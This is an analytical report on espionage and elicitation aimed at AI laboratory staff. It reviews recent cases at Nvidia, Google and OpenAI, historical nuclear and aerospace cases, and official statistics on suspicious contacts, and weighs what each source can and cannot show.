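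Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, spoke to the House committees on 2 December, and lawmakers said afterwards that he had contradicted Jensen Huang. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter said that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, and that she asked while he was travelling there with President Trump. Meeks complained that Jensen Huang had left this out of his interview the day before Teter spoke. Nvidia declined to comment.

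She may simply have wanted a new job and asked a powerful friend for one. If she was working for an intelligence service, the post would have given her lasting access to the company, and RAND's 2024 list of attack routes includes placing candidates in sensitive jobs. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right, and Meeks's account of the conversation is second-hand.

Huang's denial that he disclosed anything is relevant evidence, but it isn't conclusive. People often don't realise that they gave something away to a skilled questioner, so he could be sincere and still be wrong. The same reasoning would apply to anyone, guilty or innocent, so it adds nothing to the case against him. Messages between the two, or a record of what Alice Huang passed on, would be much better evidence, but nobody has published any.

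The lawmakers were more worried about chips than about conversation. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the main questions were not about "who Mr. Huang slept with" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She wanted to know how Nvidia had come to put national security at risk for profit.

Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed was responsible. He also said that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's checks on its shipments, after which Teter put it on a no-sale list. If the allegation against Alice Huang is true, access to the chief executive may have mattered more than information. A close relationship with a chief executive could help a customer get scarce chips, or discourage staff from asking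 awkward questions, even if no secrets are disclosed.

Staff training might not prevent a case like this. An employee in a secret affair has strong personal reasons not to report it, and colleagues who might notice something odd don't know about it. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia would improve its security training and that its chief security officer would now report directly to him. The new reporting line would help little if the chief executive were again the person at risk, because the security officer would have to raise the matter with him. It might be safer to raise it with the board's new committee on national security and export controls.

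### Theft, recording and intimidation

Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, has become the standard example of AI espionage. On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

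Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended this between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was taking the files. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, Ding applied to a Chinese government-backed talent programme later in 2023. Because he applied after the thefts, the application is weak evidence of his intent during them.

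On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too lenient for a "systematic and brazen" theft. Ding is appealing the conviction, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

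Some later press coverage omits the August reversal. In October 2026, Mint carried a Wall Street Journal article stating that a jury had convicted Ding of giving Google's material to China, and in December IANS cited the January verdict. A count of AI espionage convictions based on such articles would be one too high.

The US Department of Justice says that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. He later told potential investors, without being coaxed, that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

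An outsider approached Ding, but it is unclear whether this happened before he began stealing files. The indictment dates his first upload to 21 May 2022, and prosecutors say he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up around June. Reuters reports that he began stealing while the company was courting him, whereas Mint dates the company's offer to several months after the first uploads. The job offer may have prompted the thefts, or Ding may have begun collecting files to make himself attractive to employers. None of these accounts mentions the start-up asking him for Google's files. Better monitoring of uploads could have caught him in either case. Checking who was using his badge might also have helped, since prosecutors say an intern scanned it to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China.

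Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who worked at OpenAI as an engineering lead, installed a recording device there around 28 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, OpenAI found it two days later in an executive conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI examined the device, identified Alfozan as the likely culprit, called in the FBI and dismissed him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

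Senior officials have made claims about the case that go beyond the charge. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case had implications for national security. In November, however, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign government's agent or a thief of trade secrets. Judge Alex Tse then ordered his release on a $1 million bond. Tse remarked that the case was not, at that point, a "spy story", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*.

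The prosecution is still suspicious. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI, and that his computer held trade-secret material. Key4biz reports that one of the meetings was with representatives of a foreign government. The prosecutor's remarks don't contradict the earlier statement, because an engineer can have trade secrets on a computer without having stolen them.

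The recordings are harder to explain away, but it is unclear when or how they were made. A device that spent two days in one conference room seems unlikely to have recorded dozens of meetings, so some recordings may have come from elsewhere. Prosecutors say they are still investigating what Alfozan meant to do with them. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove illusory.

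In October the prosecution had also pointed to Alfozan's frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). After Alfozan's release, prosecutors asked the judge to return him to custody, citing what KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes as extensive ties to Saudi Arabia. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Such ties are mainly relevant to whether he might flee before trial, and they don't show that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him to record his colleagues.

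Even if a jury accepts the whole charge, this would not be elicitation, because the people in the conference room were talking to colleagues they had good reason to trust. Practice at deflecting a stranger's questions would not have helped them, though regular searches of meeting rooms might have.

The Palantir case is further still from elicitation. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man and accused him of following and intimidating a Palantir employee. Key4biz reports that, according to investigators, he acted for the Russian government, which wanted to frighten staff because of the company's support for Ukraine. Nothing in that account suggests that he wanted information from the employee.

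### Why the visitor techniques are missing from the record

None of these accounts describes peppering, divide and conquer or switched visitors at an AI laboratory. The Google engineer was alone when the woman approached him, which gave her one of the advantages of divide and conquer, but he seems to have been travelling, and nobody had drawn him away from an escort. Mulvenon described repeated LinkedIn requests to one consultant but did not say that they contained the same question.

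This absence is only weak evidence that nobody uses the techniques. Newspapers and prosecutors were not surveying how visitors behave at laboratories, and each technique is easy to overlook unless colleagues compare notes or somebody checks a name. The cases that became public involved more conspicuous evidence, such as a device behind a television or thousands of copied pages.

The approaches that employees notice are also a biased sample of all approaches. Employees who gave nothing away are more likely to have sensed that something was wrong than those who disclosed something. Suppose outsiders make 1,000 approaches, of which 100 succeed, and employees notice one in ten of the failures but only one in a hundred of the successes. They will report 90 failures and one success, so the security team will see a success rate of about 1% when the true rate is 10%.

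If 500 of the 1,000 approaches succeed and the rates of noticing stay the same, employees report 50 failures and five successes, an apparent success rate of about 9%. Outsiders are succeeding five times as often as before, yet the security team receives 55 reports instead of 91. A low number of reports could therefore mean either that few people are trying or that those who try often succeed.

Court cases have the opposite bias. Prosecutors need evidence of a crime, and someone who copied files or accepted money leaves far more of it than someone who asked a question and got nowhere. Calder Walton, a historian of intelligence, has made the related point that we can learn little from famous cases about approaches that failed. Ding and Abouammo, the former Twitter employee, are well known because prosecutors could prove that Ding stole files and that Abouammo passed on private data. An engineer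 who ignored a similar offer would not go on trial and probably would not appear in a newspaper. The convictions therefore don't show that most approaches work, just as the gym story doesn't show that most fail.

The number of cases also depends on how hard the authorities look. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce Departments set up in 2023 to fight technology theft, had charged 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people cited by the New York Times. The White House claimed a 42% rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025. Either change could alter the number of public cases even if spying did not change.

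Holden Triplett, who led the FBI's offices in Russia and China and later co-founded a security consultancy, says that spies are much more common than media reports suggest. In his view, the authorities usually fail to catch them, and companies keep quiet about those who are caught. He estimates that there are more than 1,000 intelligence officers in Silicon Valley, but World Journal gives no basis for the figure.

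Other specialists have made similar claims. Austin Berglas, who used to run the FBI's cyber division in New York, told the New York Times that the public cases are the tip of the iceberg. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, said after Alfozan's arrest that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". These specialists understand espionage and are probably right that much of it stays hidden. But Watt's ratio of one to six has no evident source, and he drew it from a case in which prosecutors have not alleged spying. Triplett and Watt also work for firms that benefit when companies take the threat seriously.

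NDTV's *Sex, Spies and Silicon Valley* reports that Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher who has publicly criticised the laboratories' approach to safety, is 90% certain that spies have already infiltrated the big AI laboratories. His experience inside two of them makes his opinion worth hearing, but the article reports no incident or other evidence for his estimate. The estimate also concerns spies working at the laboratories, not outsiders asking staff questions.

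Coxon could also easily be right even if almost every researcher goes through a whole career without meeting a spy. If the laboratories employ 10,000 people between them, and each has the same independent chance of being a spy, that chance needs to be only about one in 4,300 for there to be a 90% chance of at least one spy.

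## Documented cases from nuclear, aerospace and government work

Public accounts of approaches to AI staff rarely include what the outsider asked. Court records and official inquiries from other fields sometimes do, because investigators seized the messages or obtained a confession. Neither these cases nor the ones from AI companies are a random sample, but some of these show how an approach moved from a harmless opening to a request for secrets.

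### Yanjun Xu and the invitation to give a talk

Yanjun Xu was a career officer in China's Ministry of State Security, which runs the country's foreign intelligence work. His job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), a Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals ruling, describes how, between 2013 and 2018, he and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign aviation companies to give presentations in China, paid their travel costs, and gave them more money afterwards. Xu generally chose people with connections to China. He often used the name Qu Hui and claimed to be a director of a provincial science association.

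Chinese aviation experts met Xu before each visit to learn which technology he wanted. They then met the guest, and later judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. Because they were real engineers with a professional interest in the subject, the guest would have found it hard to tell them from any other university audience. They could also give Xu follow-up questions that an intelligence officer without engineering training could not have thought of.

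Besides drawing information out of guests in conversation, Xu worked with other officers to hack or copy their computers in their hotel rooms while colleagues took the guests to dinner, according to the Justice Department's 2022 press release *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. A guest who deflected every question could therefore still have files stolen.

David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, specialised in the composite fan blades of GE's jet engines, which the Justice Department says no other company had been able to duplicate. In March 2017 Chen Feng, who claimed to run the international exchange office of an aeronautics university in Nanjing, invited him through LinkedIn to give a talk and suggested composite materials in aircraft engines as a subject. Zheng agreed to speak during a family visit to China. The table lists the requests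 that followed.

| When | What Xu's side offered or asked for | What the employee's side did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A university talk with travel paid | Zheng accepted and did not tell GE |
| May–June 2017 | The talk, then $3,500 and a standing invitation to return | Zheng had copied five restricted GE training files to his own computer before leaving |
| January 2018 | "System specification, design process" information | Sent a two-page GE document with a warning label, under FBI control |
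| February 2018 | A meeting in Europe, and a list of the files on the work computer | Continued the correspondence under FBI control |
| Before the April meeting | The work computer itself, with its files also copied to a portable drive | Insisted on meeting in Belgium |

A list of file names would have shown Xu exactly which documents to ask for, though it may look harmless because it contains no engineering. His requests grew in small steps, from a public talk to general design information, then the list, and finally the computer.

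The FBI interviewed Zheng in November 2017, and he agreed to cooperate in return for not being prosecuted. The Justice Department says the FBI then took over the correspondence, posing as him, whereas Davis says Zheng wrote to Xu at the FBI's direction. In both accounts, the FBI controlled the replies to every request from January 2018 onwards, and the willingness to help was feigned. The exchange is good evidence of what Xu wanted and how he asked for it, but it doesn't show how much Zheng would have disclosed without the FBI.

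Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he came to meet Zheng. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes and blank memory cards. Police also found photographs of Zheng and his family, and a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions and a diagram about GE's fan blades. If the note was for that meeting, Xu had held back his most specific questions for more than a year after the first friendly message.

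A jury convicted him in November 2021, and he received 20 years in prison. The counts specific to GE were for attempted espionage and attempted theft. The appeal court upheld the conviction and sentence in July 2024 and rejected his arguments again in an amended opinion that August, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024).

Davis does not mention any security training that Zheng had received. Zheng clearly knew the main rule, because he told Chen that he would have to sign an agreement not to discuss his own work or share GE's proprietary information. But he did not tell GE about the invitation. Training that only taught him what was confidential would therefore have added little. A habit of reporting paid invitations could have alerted GE eight months before the FBI interviewed him.

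The FBI's investigation, rather than a report by Zheng, exposed the approach. Davis's account begins with the FBI already looking into the trip and does not explain why the FBI was interested. GE then supplied the labelled document, and the Justice Department later praised the company's cooperation throughout the investigation and prosecution.

### Peter Lee's nods

Peter Lee, a physicist, worked at the Livermore and Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratories and at TRW, a defence contractor. In October 1997 he confessed to the FBI that he had given classified information to Chinese scientists. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Investigation of Peter Lee* (2001) describes in unusual detail how the scientists asked for it.

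On 9 January 1985, Lee met Chen Nengkuan, from the academy responsible for China's nuclear weapons programme, in a Beijing hotel room. Chen told Lee he had classified questions to ask and that Lee could answer just by nodding yes or no. Chen then drew a hohlraum, a device scientists use with lasers to create very small nuclear detonations that they study when designing weapons. Lee admitted that he answered the questions even though he knew they were classified.

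Chen took him to another hotel the next day, where a group of weapons scientists was waiting. For two hours Lee answered their questions and drew diagrams of his own. He also discussed problems in the US nuclear testing programme.

Letting Lee nod may have made the first step feel smaller than it was, because he did not have to say anything, write anything down or hand over a document. Within a day, he had gone from confirming Chen's diagram to drawing his own. Questions that can be answered with a nod are useful only to someone who already has a good guess to check, and Chen's diagram suggests that he did. The approach was not elicitation in the strict sense, because Chen said openly that the questions were classified.

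In May 1997 Lee lectured in Beijing to nearly 30 scientists about using radar to detect submerged submarines. When someone asked how his work applied to anti-submarine warfare, he showed them an image of a ship's wake, drew a graph, and told them where to filter the data to find a vessel's wake more easily. His hosts kept the graphs and brought them to a second lecture in another city a few days later.

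A question after a lecture is much closer to ordinary elicitation, because any curious scientist might have asked it. But Lee had brought the image from the United States to show them, and he repeatedly told the FBI that he had revealed classified information on purpose.

The public record contains little about Lee's motives. When he pleaded guilty over the 1985 disclosures, prosecutors said he had admitted that he "intended to help the Chinese", but this was their summary of his admission rather than his own explanation. A Justice Department lawyer thought Lee might have argued in his defence at trial that he wanted to discourage China from carrying out nuclear tests.

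How much damage Lee did is disputed. The Energy Department concluded that he had given China's weapons programme significant material help. The same Justice Department lawyer called the importance of the information questionable, partly because the government had already declassified what Lee admitted disclosing in 1985 by the time it discovered the crime. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Scientists Defend Southland Spy* describes a letter in which leading Chinese physicists insisted that his lectures had concerned only basic research, a claim that is hard to reconcile with his guilty plea.

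The committee's report also needs some caution. Specter (2001), in *Reports On The Cases Of Dr. Wen Ho Lee*, acknowledged when he released it that the subcommittee had been unable to reach bipartisan agreement on a report. The report quotes the 1999 Cox Report, a congressional inquiry into Chinese espionage, on the threat to American submarines. Scholars at Stanford judged the Cox Report flawed, according to Stanford Magazine's *On Chinese Spying, They Beg to Differ* (2000). The description of the hotel meetings comes from Lee's confession and does not depend on the Cox Report.

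Lee had almost certainly sat through many security briefings in more than two decades at weapons laboratories and a defence contractor, although the Senate Judiciary Committee does not describe any. Better training in spotting elicitation would have made no difference in that hotel room, because Chen told Lee what he was asking.

TRW had a procedure that might have caught the 1997 disclosures. After the trip, Lee filled in a questionnaire asking whether foreigners had requested technical information, and he answered that they had not. The FBI learned otherwise because it had been investigating him for years. It had monitored his phone calls and emails, and it concluded that the receipts he produced to show he had paid for the trip were false. He confessed after failing a polygraph test.

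The questionnaire could not detect a lie, but it was useful in prosecuting him, because his false answers were one of the two offences to which he pleaded guilty. He was sentenced to a year in a community corrections facility, 3,000 hours of community service and a $20,000 fine.

### Soviet delegations and a late change of itinerary

Xu and the people who questioned Lee brought the experts to China. In the 1970s, Soviet intelligence more often sent its own people to the United States, under agreements for scientific and commercial cooperation. In *The Farewell Dossier*, an article published by the CIA, Weiss describes these visits from the viewpoint of a White House official who worked on controlling technology exports. He reports that about a third of a 100-person agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers.

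Weiss describes a visit by senior figures from the Soviet computer and electronics industry, who obtained a visa to see a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary. Weiss says they waited so that the Defense Department would not have time to object, and that this was legal.

Vetting the visitors' names would not have helped, because only the destinations had changed. A rule against late changes would have to cover the itinerary as well as the guest list.

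On a tour of Boeing, a Soviet guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples from the floor. Weiss does not say whether the samples proved useful. The guest could collect them without leaving the group or asking a question, so an escort trained only to listen for odd questions would have missed him.

Officials who watched these delegations began to suspect a coordinated effort, but other parts of the government told them there was no evidence. Evidence came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer secretly working for French intelligence. He supplied about 4,000 documents on the KGB's technology collection, which showed that the KGB had met between two thirds and three quarters of its requirements. That figure covers every method the KGB used, so it does not show how much visitors learned on tours.

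Weiss took part in the policy he describes. He tells each delegation story in a sentence or two, without naming the visitors, and does not say whether the host companies had trained anyone. In his account, a spy inside the KGB, rather than an alert host, revealed the scale of the effort.

### What auditors found at the weapons laboratories

In *Department of Energy* (1997), the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined foreign visits to the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories. The report covers 5,472 visits between 1994 and 1996 from countries the Energy Department considered sensitive. The department obtained background checks for 892 of those visits.

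| Laboratory | Visits from sensitive countries | Background checks | Share checked | Unescorted access after hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 1,602 | 700 | 44% | Not for visitors from sensitive countries |
| Los Alamos | 2,714 | 139 | 5% | Allowed |
| Sandia | 1,156 | 53 | 5% | Allowed until November 1996, then only with approval |

The last column concerns "controlled areas", which held sensitive but unclassified information. Most foreign visitors went there rather than to areas where staff did classified work. Government Executive (1997) reported that only 199 of the 1,464 Chinese visitors and 451 of the 2,237 Russian visitors had a check.

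Los Alamos and Sandia checked so few people because the Energy Department had exempted them from part of its rule in 1994. The checks were slow and expensive, and backlogs had forced the laboratories to cancel some visits. GAO documented 13 people with suspected foreign intelligence connections who entered the two laboratories without a check, though it could not confirm that any had compromised US security.

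About 4% of the completed checks found derogatory information. If the same share applied to the 4,580 visits without a new check, about 180 of them would have involved someone with derogatory information on record. This estimate is rough because the laboratories did not choose at random whom to check, and some visitors already had a current result on file.

The Energy Department replied that GAO overstated the value of background checks. The objection had some merit, because a bad result rarely kept a visitor out. Officials normally responded by tightening the escort rules or limiting which buildings the visitor could enter and which subjects could be discussed. The checks therefore served mainly to warn hosts, and most hosts at Los Alamos and Sandia received no such warning.

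The hosts also had to decide whether a planned discussion was sensitive. The laboratories identified 72 visits that involved sensitive subjects. GAO looked at 167 others and found many that also appeared to involve them, including 16 visits and assignments to Livermore on inertial confinement fusion, the field in which Lee had made his 1985 disclosures. Laboratory managers said that most of this research was unclassified and widely published. Energy Department officials answered that a host could not know what a particular visitor's country still lacked.

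The officials' answer shows a weakness in asking employees to use their judgement, because the person who knows the science best may not know which detail the listener is missing. After the start of the period GAO studied, Livermore brought in a reviewer with nuclear weapons experience to examine proposed visits from sensitive countries, so the host no longer made the decision alone.

In some cases, laboratory employees inadvertently revealed classified information to foreign visitors at unclassified workshops and conferences. GAO doesn't say whether a visitor's question prompted any of these disclosures, so they may have been plain mistakes rather than successful elicitation. One department sent a newsletter containing classified information to 11 foreign visitors, and another laboratory left six boxes marked as sensitive in a hallway that visitors used.

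Staff also worked around the rules. After a laboratory restricted after-hours access for some of the visitors helping one host with his research, the host moved the visitors and the research off site. In a test at another building, a security team without badges removed a complete computer and talked openly about taking more. An employee saw them but did not challenge them.

The laboratories briefed hosts before some visits and debriefed them afterwards, with counterintelligence officers choosing which visits to cover. In 1996 Los Alamos had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time counterintelligence staff for about 2,800 foreign visits, or roughly 11 per working day. The Energy Department had set no performance measures for these programmes and had not evaluated them. GAO could describe many failures, but without an evaluation nobody could say whether briefed hosts disclosed less than unbriefed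 ones.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* had already found similar problems in 1988. It examined 181 visitors from communist countries, 176 of whom needed a background check. The Energy Department did not obtain the necessary data for 119 of them and completed only six checks before the visitor arrived. GAO also found that the department had not requested background data on about 10% of a larger group of 637 visitors, who were associated with organisations that concerned GAO.

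GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998), testimony given to Congress that October, reported that the controls were still ineffective and that the problems of 1988 essentially persisted. Some rules had changed by then; Sandia, for example, had begun confining long-term foreign visitors to designated zones where they could work with their own project teams. The testimony relied heavily on findings from the year before, so it is weak evidence on whether these newer measures worked.

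### Sham consultancies and former officials

More recent approaches can happen remotely, without a delegation or a trip abroad. Late in 2025 someone calling himself Keven Lee, from a firm called Foresight and Strategy, contacted a former senior State Department official who had worked on national security. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* reports that, after an online job interview, a supposed executive offered to pay for a 1,000-word brief on US policy towards Venezuela. He wanted it to draw on the official's conversations with State Department colleagues.

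That request made the official suspicious. Former diplomats commonly write paid briefs on foreign policy, but a client who wants private conversations is paying for access rather than analysis. The timing also suggested a purpose, because the approach came weeks before a US operation removed Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, had already linked the firm to a group of fake companies that it considered probably Chinese. Its researchers relied on website registrations in China and the sites' shared technical infrastructure. The former official did not reach that conclusion independently, and China's embassy said it was not familiar with the websites.

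The official exposed this approach by recognising that the request was odd and later speaking to a reporter. This is the only case in this section that came to light through the target's own judgement. Nextgov/FCW does not say what training the official had received. Years in a national security role may well have helped, but experience of how policy work is normally commissioned could have been enough. Searching for the firm's name might have helped sooner, because Nextgov/FCW had reported on the network in September.

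The same researchers later found more than 100 websites in a wider network. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications* (2026), one supposed consultancy advertised for an analyst able to obtain a US security clearance, and another had copied a news article onto its own site. Max Lesser, who led the research, said it was unclear how effective the sites had been at getting people to share sensitive material.

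Other targets did give secrets to people posing as clients. In 2025, the Justice Department announced at least five cases against current or former government personnel accused of passing on classified or sensitive information. In one, a State Department employee shared classified documents with people he believed worked for foreign consulting firms. In another, someone posing as a research client found a former Army analyst through a freelance job site, and the analyst sold them military data.

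Government employees with access to classified information routinely receive security training, so these two cases are evidence that training does not always prevent disclosure. The cases cannot show how often training succeeds, because anyone who turned such a client away would not appear in an indictment. Unlike accidentally revealing something over dinner, handing over or selling documents is also deliberate, even when the employee is wrong about who the buyer is.

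The US Army warned staff in June 2024 that outsiders might start with harmless questions online and gradually ask more sensitive ones. They might ask for opinions on Taiwan or Ukraine, or offer $1,000 for a two-page paper. In November 2025 the Army sent a broader warning about fake companies and recruiters to more than a million people. Such warnings may help readers recognise an approach, but the number of recipients does not show whether they do.

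### What carries over to AI companies

Of these cases, the invited talks are probably the closest match to what AI lab staff face. AI researchers receive many legitimate speaking invitations, often with travel paid, and LinkedIn shows outsiders who works on what. Zheng and Lee were visitors who met their questioners alone, far from colleagues, on a programme the other side had arranged. Most official advice about visitors assumes that the company is the host.

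A laboratory could ask staff to report paid invitations before accepting them and could lend them a laptop with no company files for the trip. Someone who copied the laptop's contents in a hotel room without the employee noticing would then get no company documents. Neither measure would stop a researcher who, like Lee, wanted to help the questioner.

Government classification does not carry over to AI companies. Lee knew that Chen's questions were classified, and the law made answering them a crime. AI companies can label documents as confidential, as GE did, but a method has no label when a researcher explains it aloud. Most AI secrets resemble the sensitive but unclassified subjects at the weapons laboratories, where even experienced hosts disagreed with the Energy Department about which subjects were sensitive.

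The law does protect commercial secrets. Xu went to prison over GE's proprietary technology, and prosecutors did not need to show that it was classified. But he was an intelligence officer who had asked for specific documents in writing. A researcher who carelessly confirms a result at dinner has probably committed no crime, so the threat of prosecution does little to deter the disclosures that elicitation is most likely to produce.

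AI companies without classified contracts also don't have the legal duty to report suspicious contacts that cleared contractors have, but they can require employees to report such contacts under their own employment rules. Zheng's silence and Lee's false answers show that employees may not comply, but a rule at least makes clear that they should report an invitation. The company would also need someone able to act on the reports. One counterintelligence officer facing 11 visits a day could hardly have done so.

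Managers at Livermore and the other laboratories treated work as harmless if someone had published it or eventually would. An AI researcher used to publishing may reason the same way about a method that a rival is likely to discover soon. This reasoning is sometimes right, but it leaves out the months in which the company still has a lead. If the method is public by the time the company learns of the disclosure, the harm may be as hard to show as it was in Lee's case.

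## What official counts of suspicious contacts show

Court cases can show how an approach unfolds, but not how many occur. The largest official count comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), because US rules require cleared contractors to report suspicious contacts to it. DCSA publishes the results in *Targeting U.S. Technologies*, an annual review of foreign attempts to obtain information and technology from these contractors.

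### How a contact becomes a statistic

Before DCSA counts a contact as an incident, an employee has to notice something odd and tell the company's security officer, who sends DCSA a suspicious contact report. An analyst then has to judge that the contact probably involved an attempt to gain unauthorised access to information or technology.

DCSA oversees about 13,000 facilities, according to ALXnow's *Federal security chief warns of rising threats at Alexandria conference* (2025). The agency cannot estimate how many suspicious contacts employees at these facilities fail to notice or decide not to report.

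The count includes approaches that employees ignored or refused, so an incident does not necessarily mean that anyone disclosed information. Although the count misses some attempts, it probably also includes some innocent contacts, because an analyst judges only whether a contact is probably an attempt. For example, a student who sends a résumé to a defence laboratory out of ordinary ambition could be counted.

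### Fewer reports, more incidents

DCSA's two latest sets of results cover fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, and fiscal 2025. It released the first in January 2026 and the second in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026) summarises the newer results.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious contact reports | Over 32,000 | Over 22,000 |
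| Incidents | Over 2,700 | About 2,900 |
| Incidents per 100 reports | About 8 | About 13 |
| Most common method | Résumé submission (28%) | Exploitation of experts (28%) |
| Most common means of contact | Email (32%) | Email (30%) |
| Share from East Asia and the Pacific | 43% | 48% |

Reports fell by about 31%, while incidents rose by about 7%. Neither change shows whether spying grew or shrank without an assumption about what share of contacts employees report.

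The published totals are consistent with the number of suspicious contacts falling, staying the same or rising after fiscal 2024. Suppose outsiders made 100,000 suspicious contacts that year, which would mean employees reported 32% of them. If employees reported the same share the next year, the number of contacts fell to about 69,000. If the number of contacts stayed the same, employees reported only 22%, and if the number doubled, they reported 11%.

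The number of incidents per report doesn't measure the threat either. It would rise if employees stopped reporting obvious junk mail, or if analysts accepted weaker evidence. It also depends on how companies handle duplicates. The same strange email sent to 50 employees produces a rate of 2% if each of them reports it and analysts treat it as one incident, but 100% if the security officer combines their messages into one report.

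The number of incidents could also depend on how many analysts there are. If they have time to investigate only so many cases properly, it will stay roughly constant however many reports arrive. That would fit the small rise from 2,700 to 2,900, but the published totals are not enough to confirm this.

DCSA officials have also given different figures for roughly the same period. David Cattler, then the agency's director, said in August 2025 that it had received more than 32,000 reports the previous year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, ALXnow reported. Another DCSA official, Redding, said that month that about 30,000 contacts a year produced 4,000 to 5,000 credible reports, according to Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries*.

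The published incident count gives a rate of 8%, Cattler's figures give about 9% to 13%, and Redding's give about 13% to 17%. The officials may have meant different things by "serious", "credible" and "incident", but the choice of word changes the rate by at least as much as the difference between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025.

When DCSA released the fiscal 2024 figures, it also launched an awareness campaign and asked companies to encourage employees to file reports. Fiscal 2025 was already over, so the campaign cannot have affected that year's total, but it could well raise the total for fiscal 2026 and make it difficult to compare with earlier years.

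DCSA's totals also cannot show whether training reduces disclosures. Contractors must train cleared employees in security every year, so the figures include no untrained group to compare them with. Good training should make employees report more and disclose less, but DCSA counts only the reports.

### What outsiders ask for and how they make contact

DCSA classifies each incident by method of operation (what the outsider tries to exploit) and method of contact (how the outsider reaches the target). For an emailed offer of paid consulting, the method of operation would be exploitation of experts and the method of contact would be email.

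In fiscal 2024 the most common methods of operation were résumé submission (28%), exploitation of experts (21%) and exploitation of business activities, such as partnerships and supplier relationships (16%). Most résumé submissions are attempts to get a place inside the organisation rather than elicitation, although an interview gives the applicant a chance to ask questions.

Exploitation of experts is the category closest to elicitation. ExecutiveGov reports that foreign entities often sought consultations, peer reviews or conference invitations to reach people with specialist knowledge. Yanjun Xu's invitations to aviation engineers would fit this category. Its share rose from 21% to 28% in fiscal 2025, which means incidents rose from roughly 570 to roughly 810.

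The rise could be real. Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry* describes it as a shift in focus from résumés to experts. But some cases could fit either category, such as a graduate student who sends a professor a résumé and questions about the professor's research. The whole seven-percentage-point increase would be explained if analysts had classified about 200 such cases differently. Academic résumés remained the second most common method of contact in fiscal 2025, at 15%, or about 435 incidents.

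DCSA said in January 2026 that its fiscal 2024 results showed a significant shift towards human-focused tactics over purely technical cyberattacks. Its announcement gave percentages for only one year, which isn't enough to establish a shift. The reports may also overstate the human-focused share of all attempts, because software can block many cyberattacks before an employee sees them but let through a polite request for advice. Still, résumés and requests for advice are common enough in the reports that contractors have good reason to train recruiters and researchers to check them.

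The people asking are also not always clearly spies. In the fiscal 2025 results, commercial entities were the most frequently identified type of collector in several regions. Some may have been front companies, but others may have wanted a competitor's technology or a way around export controls. An employee usually doesn't need to know which to decide whether to answer, because the information needs protection either way.

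### Whether delegation visits are common

The recent statistics do not support the visitor pamphlet's claim that delegation visits are one of the most common ways of targeting contractors. Visits were not among the leading categories in either year. In fiscal 2025, the three most common methods of contact were email (30%), academic résumés (15%) and web forms (14%), so visits made up at most 14% of incidents, or about 400, and possibly far fewer.

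The claim may once have been accurate, but DCSA kept it in 2021, a year after the pandemic had stopped most international travel. This suggests whoever updated the pamphlet did not check the claim against current figures.

Some visits may also be recorded under other categories. If a supposed customer emails to propose a meeting and then brings a delegation to discuss a purchase, an analyst could reasonably record the method of operation as exploitation of business activities and the method of contact as email.

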